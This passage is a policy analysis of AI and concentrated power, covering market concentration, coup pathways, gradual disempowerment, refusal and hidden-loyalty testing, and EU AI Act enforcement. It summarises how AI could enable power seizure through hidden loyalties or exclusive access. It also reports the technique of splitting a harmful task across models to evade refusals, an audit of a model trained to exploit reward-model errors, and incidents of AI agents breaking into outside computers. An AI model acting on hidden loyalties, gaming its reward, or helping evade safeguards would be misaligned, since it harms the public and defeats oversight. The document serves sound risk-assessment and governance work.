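Estimates for models differ widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for paid model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,290 in early 2025, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent. It calls the later figure "moderately concentrated", which is right under the 2010 guidelines but not the current ones. OpenAI's 34 per cent alone contributes 1,156 points, more than Akimitsu's total for the whole market, so the two estimates must cover different periods or define the market differently. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead counts business relationships between companies, and acknowledges that revenue shares would probably show more concentration.

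A high index does not establish that a firm has harmful power, since the firm may have won its customers by offering a better product. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that the market for models will become a monopoly. They point out that training the best model is very expensive, but rivals can match it about six months later at a fraction of the cost. They add that companies now improve models mainly by having them practise in virtual environments, so data from more users no longer gives a firm a decisive advantage. An earlier Brookings analysis concluded the opposite, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run, which favours the largest provider.

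Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about prices, since a customer who can wait six months has many suppliers. But they do not cover chips or cloud computing. In one future they sketch, AI companies have no monopoly power and thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful", so a low concentration index would not rule out the political harm. A six-month lead might also be enough for someone planning to seize power.

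### Seizing or entrenching control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a leader now needs. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a case of exclusive access where a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of a new model before its release and gradually start to use it for their own ends.

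Replacing people with AI systems can remove checks on a plot to seize power. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). If obedient AI systems replace 90 of the people, that chance rises to 60 per cent. Even if the AI systems might refuse, they would not be 90 independent checks, because copies of the same model tend to make the same decision.

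One objection is that people's decisions are not independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) reviews research on coups which suggests that soldiers obey partly because they expect others to, so a group with an excellent model but no visible support might fail. Rival companies and governments would probably have similar models too. According to the same review, democracies now erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. This makes an AI-assisted coup look less likely, but a test for open conspiracies could miss the more common danger.

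The most useful measurements would come from inspecting companies and governments. An inspector could record how many people can use the newest model without its safeguards, how long they have it before anyone else, whether one person can authorise a sensitive use alone, and whether an army or police force depends on a single provider. None of these is a property of the model, which is one reason some people propose regulating AI companies instead of individual models.

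### Gradual loss of leverage

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Employers need workers, firms need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of the work, strikes and protests would put less pressure on employers and governments. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. People would still vote, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring the result.

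These losses could reinforce one another. If citizens lost their wages and lived on state payments, the state would gain leverage over them as their own influence on it declined. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are also people and could use AI to invest it. Davidson accepts that this could make a small elite extremely powerful, but doubts that everyone would lose control unless AI systems pursued their own aims. The gradual pace of change should also give people time to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

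Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own no capital. Property rights and votes also depend on a state that enforces them, so they might not survive if citizens lost much of their leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic and political indicators. The economic ones include labour's share of national income, the share of output that goes to AI systems, and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. The political ones include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and how much elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence policy. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its members. Some of the indicators are also ambiguous. For example, laws were growing longer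 well before anyone used AI to draft them.

The rates of disempowering conversations in the Claude study do not fill this gap. Sharma and colleagues measured a user's distorted beliefs or actions in a particular situation, and they distinguish this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That loss could occur without any distortion, for example if an AI system took over someone's job but their conversations with it were accurate.

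### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the easiest of these indicators to obtain. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production.

This measure of labour's share covers only employees, while broader measures also count part of what self-employed people earn. That difference, rather than a sudden fall, explains why this figure is about ten points below the 60 per cent or so that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century.

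Labour's share of income has fallen, but some of the causes are older than generative AI. Akimitsu cites research by Autor and colleagues that links the long decline to the growth of very profitable "superstar" firms since the early 1980s. Akimitsu also cites a study by Barkai, who found that the shares of labour and capital fell together while pure profits rose. This suggests that firms were charging more relative to their costs and not simply replacing workers with machines.

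Even the part of a fall in labour's share of national income that AI causes may not come from replacing workers. Suppose pay is half of national income, and chip companies then earn extra profits equal to 1 per cent of that income. Labour's share falls to 49.5 per cent (50/101), although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Those profits might still give the companies' owners more political influence, but that influence would come from market dominance, not from workers becoming less useful.

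Labour's share of income is far too coarse a measure to show the effect of one model. In the extreme case considered earlier, one model eliminated 0.5 per cent of jobs. If those jobs had average pay and all of that pay went to profits, labour's share would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. An ordinary change in profits could cause the same fall.

People's leverage also depends on what would happen if they stopped working, which their pay does not measure. A few hundred air traffic controllers can close a country's airports, although their wages are a tiny part of its income. Researchers could therefore study whether similar strikes stop less of an industry's output as its firms adopt AI. Such a decline would be more direct evidence of lost leverage than a fall in workers' share of national income, but it would still reflect the combined effect of all the AI and other equipment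 those firms used.

### Tests for refusal and hidden loyalties

Model-level evaluation can help most with the problem of small groups seizing control, because some developers have published principles that models can be tested against. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts in the past. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes.

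Evaluators can test for refusal by asking a model to help cancel an election, intimidate judges or put a secret command into a military system. They also need similar but legitimate requests, such as a lawful plan to postpone a vote after a flood, because refusing both would show only that the model avoids the subject. The hardest cases resemble the gradual erosion of democracy, in which a leader appoints loyal officials or changes procedures one at a time and each step may be legal.

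People can also divide a harmful project into requests that look harmless. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated this for other kinds of misuse in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refused harmful requests, and the harmful parts to a weaker model that did not. The combination succeeded far more often than either model alone. A high refusal rate for one model therefore gives limited protection if another model will do the harmful parts.

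A hidden loyalty is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it has a chance to serve the hidden interest. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

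That is encouraging for auditors with full access, but most outsiders have only the access that the fourth team had. The teams also knew that there was something to find. A test of a million ordinary conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a loyalty that appeared in only one of every ten million. An audit also applies only to the weights the auditors received. Insiders could retrain a copy afterwards, or use a version that was never trained to refuse, so someone also has to check which version is running and who can replace it.

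Even a model that passed every such test could contribute to concentration of power by the other two routes. Customers might trust it enough to give it 90 per cent of the market, which would put the index above 8,100. Employers could lawfully use it to replace staff, and governments could lawfully use it to replace officials, without making any request it should refuse.

### How experts rank the risk

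With so little direct measurement, researchers have asked experts how serious the danger is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

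Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, and each scored 3.49. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions (95 per cent interval 12 to 25 per cent), and an 11 per cent chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, by 26.8 per cent.

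The exact rank means little, because a difference of 0.02 points is negligible. The study's definition of the risk also combines concentrated power, concentrated resources and unequal benefits, so the result does not show which of the three worried people. "Catastrophic" covered anything from financial losses above $100 billion to the global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 18 per cent could have been imagining completely different events.

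Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and may be more worried about those risks than other people are. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. There is no history of similar events against which to check the estimates for power centralisation.

Expert judgement can still help a government decide what to monitor before good data exist, and experts' written reasons can reveal mechanisms that an index omits. In this study, experts pointed to self-reinforcing advantages, since the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards in a model cannot resolve such structural risks. Expert judgement cannot replace records of who owns computing power or who can use an unreleased model, and an average opinion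 about AI as a whole does not show any one model's contribution. It would be more useful to ask the same experts to forecast quantities that someone will later measure, such as the three largest cloud providers' combined share in 2028, because the accuracy of their forecasts would indicate how much weight to give their other answers.

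## What European law asks of a model's provider

Most of the evidence about concentrated power, jobs and public knowledge comes from whole markets and countries. The European Union nevertheless requires companies to assess risks to society one model at a time. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, keep it secure, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use.

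In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A provider that does not sign must convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, and can expect more requests for information.

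### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

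Most of the difficulty comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false content, among possible systemic risks. It adds that these risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recital 111 treats a significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities when the Commission decides which models the rules cover. The provider of a widely used model with moderate capabilities could therefore have to assess systemic risks even though, on a literal reading of the definition, the model poses none.

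Whether a harm qualifies can depend on which models' capabilities count. If the risk must come from something only the best current models can do, a chatbot's everyday factual errors don't qualify, however many people they mislead, because weaker models make them too. Job losses might qualify at first and then stop qualifying once cheaper models could do the same work, even though the jobs would still be gone. If the risk only has to come from advanced general-purpose models as a group, job losses could qualify for as long as those models caused them. The definition refers to models in the plural, which leaves room for this broader reading, but the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter prefer the narrower one.

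### Four compulsory risks and a list of candidates

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to the harm to public knowledge, but the code limits it to the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. That would cover a campaign that used a chatbot to deceive voters, but probably not a model that misinforms people by mistake or flatters them because users reward flattery, even if the model did more damage.

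For everything else, an appendix to the code gives examples that providers have to draw on when they list the risks their model might pose. These include risks to economic security, democratic processes, freedom of information and public mental health, and risks from concentration of power. The appendix therefore covers all the main population-scale harms, but a provider has to assess one of them fully only if it decides that the risk is systemic.

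### Lost entry-level hiring, step by step

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that does junior analysts' work better than its previous model did. The table shows how the code would apply to the risk of lost entry-level hiring.

| Step | What the code requires | What the provider might do | Can it stop there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Compile risks that could be systemic | Include lost hiring under economic security | Hardly, because economic security is one of the examples |
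| Identify | Decide which of them are systemic | Ask whether the loss is specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, if it can justify the answer "no" |
| Gather | Collect information that is not tied to one model | Review payroll studies, forecasts and surveys | No |
| Evaluate | Run state-of-the-art tests of the model | Compare the old and new models on junior analysts' tasks | No |
| Model and estimate | Describe how the harm could happen, and how likely and severe it is | Work from the test results to adoption and hiring | No, but it may give the estimate in words |
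| Monitor | Collect information after release | Study how business customers use the model | No, but it need not obtain employment records |
| Accept or reject | Compare the risk with criteria set in advance | Apply its own limit for lost jobs | Yes, if the risk is within that limit |

The provider could most easily stop at risk identification, by arguing that employers were already hiring fewer juniors when they had only older models, so the risk isn't specific to the newest capabilities. Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to describe how it identified risks.

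The code also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, and lost hiring has only some of them. The risk grows with a model's capabilities and number of users, and the loss may be hard to reverse if a generation misses its early training. But it happens slowly, and no small group of people can trigger it. Signatories also accept that they should consider how adoption is likely to grow where data are too poor for a complete assessment, so inconclusive payroll studies would be a weak reason for leaving the risk out.

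If the provider continues, it can usefully estimate the difference between its two models. If a model has 30 per cent of AI use and its new version saves a tenth more time, the earlier extreme case gives a loss of about 0.05 per cent of employment, or 100,000 jobs in a workforce of 200 million. The likely figure is much lower. The provider could publish this calculation with its assumptions, but the code also accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", which would give the AI Office almost nothing to check.

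The last step leaves even more to the provider. For the four compulsory risks, it has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The code lets providers use other criteria where capability levels are unsuitable. They would be unsuitable for lost hiring, because the same capability can raise or lower employment depending on how customers respond to lower prices. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, although they have to do so before they know what a new model can do. One provider might set its limit at 10,000 jobs and another at a million. Both would have to justify their choice, but the code gives no figure to judge them by.

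It's also unclear what a provider should do if the risk exceeded its limit. The code's examples of safeguards include filters, training a model to refuse certain requests, and giving access in stages. A model that refused to do a junior analyst's work would also refuse to help a small firm that couldn't afford an analyst. Withdrawing the model would mostly send its customers to rivals. Staged access is more promising, because the provider could compare hiring at the first firms to get the model with hiring at similar firms still waiting for it.

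### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Providers can do less work on a model that, for a given risk, is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The older model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, score more than negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks, or have any other known feature that would materially increase the risk. If both models meet these conditions, the provider does not need outside evaluators to test the new one for that risk.

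The provider must also know the older model in detail, which it can assume for its own models but could rarely claim for a rival's closed model. This restriction is valuable because it prevents a company from skipping these tests by pointing out that a competitor's model is just as bad.

However, the rule can miss a harm that grows with the number of models or users. In the earlier market of three models, using any of them raised a person's risk by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose that A's provider releases a cheaper model, D, with the same benchmark scores and the same risk per user. If D attracts 20 million people who used no AI before, there will be 40,000 more cases. A strict regulator could object, because the code lists the number of users as a source of risk, but the benchmark scores would not show the increase. If ten companies each released such a model, none of them would have to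 estimate the total.

### What companies publish

The largest developers' public policies focus on sudden or catastrophic harm. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI gives its closest attention to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The loss of entry-level jobs could be severe by OpenAI's standard, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but the losses would accumulate slowly and governments could remedy some of the harm. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and said it would address persuasion in other ways. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, though only for severe harm in high-stakes settings.

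The reports that accompany new models sometimes include measurements relevant to more diffuse harms. According to early figures from real use in OpenAI's report on GPT-5 (August 2025), sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. Only the provider could have made this comparison, but it does not measure what users came to believe, so it does not assess harm to public knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic also study the effects of AI on work, but they publish that research, such as GDPval and the Economic Index, separately from their safety frameworks.

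Under the code, providers send their full reports to the AI Office. They need to publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CSET criticises as a serious limit on public scrutiny. An economist would usually have no way to find out whether a provider had considered lost hiring, or why it had set that risk aside.

### The dispute over scope

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the group that drafted the safety chapter. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the training threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to make clear that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

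The main argument for a narrow scope comes from the wording of the definition, but there are practical reasons too. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges several drawbacks of a wider scope. More companies would have to comply, attention might shift away from the gravest dangers, rules about bias could be politically contentious, and the regulator would need expertise in social effects as well as security. A narrow scope also suits the available tests. By testing a model, an evaluator can learn a good deal about whether it would help someone attack a computer network, but much less about whether employers will stop hiring.

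Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, opposed the narrow approach in its comments on the first draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argues that the draft almost entirely missed the likely main source of systemic harm, which is companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale without meaning to hurt anyone. Hugging Face compared such harm to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. It thought the list of risks reflected the priorities of a few large developers, and that persuasion depends too much on context to evaluate in a model. It wanted independent researchers to lead the study of risks and developers to supply the information they needed.

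The final code partly does this, because signatories must use evidence that is not tied to one model when they design their tests. But the drafters also cut the compulsory risks from six to four, dropping large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face was probably right that ordinary commercial use would cause more of the everyday harm. Still, the categories it proposed covered failures in critical settings, information security and large-scale abuse, so it did not offer a way to assess lost jobs either.

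Röttger and colleagues suggest using reach as an additional criterion. They argue that a slight political or cultural bias in a model, even one with ordinary capabilities, can add up to an effect on society if millions of people use it. They expect such harms to be less severe than the worst frontier risks but think the harms are almost certainly happening already. They leave out disruption of the labour market because it comes from the wide use of AI in general, while the Act regulates specific models. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it means the EU's main law on these models may do little about labour disruption, the most familiar population-scale harm.

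Röttger and colleagues propose that any company that gives many people access to models, whatever its size, should report each month how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests. A business with a single account might serve a million people through its app, so that business would also report its users. Some people would be counted twice. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys as an alternative because people seldom know which version of a model they are using.

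These reports would supply the usage figures that incident counts and measures of variety lack, but they would not measure harm or include people who are affected without using a model.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes classifying models by their harmful tendencies as well as their capabilities. Every general-purpose model would first undergo inexpensive capability tests, with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a threshold, and models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo safety benchmarks for particular risks. The rationale is that a model may be dangerous even if it is not among the most capable.

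For population-scale harms, the gain would be modest. A benchmark for bias or flattery could show which of two versions of a model is more biased or flattering. But existing safety benchmarks cover only some risks, and none could measure a model's effect on a company's hiring decisions. The Commission has not adopted either study's proposal as its position.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

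The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients and two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency.

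OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office's requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By early December the Commission was preparing its first formal cases against the two companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

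Enforcement has thus begun with events that have a date, a victim and a known model. The AI Office's other priorities look similar. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This focus is understandable given the office's resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The drafting chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The questions about monitoring could still help with slower harms if the answers showed what providers know about how each version is used.

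The Commission's strongest power is poorly suited to those harms. A spokesman said in September that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but a recall achieves little if users can switch to equally harmful models. Christoph describes a procedure better suited to improving a model. In talks with the Commission, a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, a provider could commit to releasing a new version to randomly chosen users first and measuring its effects on them.

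### Rules for platforms, companies and employers

The EU's Digital Services Act places a comparable duty on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess how their service contributes to illegal content and to harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health and children. The duty depends on audience size, so nobody has to show that a risk is specific to an advanced capability. The assessment also covers the whole service, including its design and recommendations, which is closer to what people experience than a model on its own. This makes the Digital Services Act a better framework for misinformation than the AI Act.

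The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to undergo independent audits and provide data to approved researchers, whereas the AI Act's code gives outside evaluators access to the model but not to records of its use. The Commission can fine platforms up to 6 per cent of turnover. It opened its first cases within months but took more than two years to impose a fine. That fine, €120 million on X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Even so, each platform assesses only its own service, and job losses are not among the risks it has to consider.

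American state laws have a narrower scope. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. If a million people each lost $2,000 in wages, the total loss would be $2 billion, but there would be no single incident and no damaged property. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on severe harm. A developer can tell fairly easily what such laws require, but the laws do not cover harm that builds up across a population.

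A duty to disclose would instead require providers to publish monthly users for each version, broad categories of use, and measured differences between versions. Statistical offices and independent researchers would then estimate the effects. Providers would not have to predict national employment, which they lack the data to do and have little incentive to do frankly. The weakness is that nobody would have to act on these estimates.

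Other proposals would regulate the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the rules should apply to the largest developers, which a regulator could identify by their spending on research and development. One advantage is that such rules could cover improvements that come from better tools rather than from training a new model, as in the Remote Labor Index. A threshold based on training would miss these gains, and so might an assessment completed before the provider added the tools, although the EU's code requires an update if a model's tools or uses change materially. Regulators of companies could also examine who may use an unreleased model, which matters more for concentration of power than any benchmark score.

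Company-level rules would not make it easier to divide a fall in hiring among several providers, and they would leave out the employers who make the hiring decisions. The AI Act does treat employers' software for screening job applicants as high-risk, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the resulting duties. Those duties could protect an applicant from a biased rejection, but they do not apply when a firm gives the work to a chatbot and never advertises the post. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its form for announcing mass layoffs whether automation is a cause, but firms do not have to file the form for a job they never fill.
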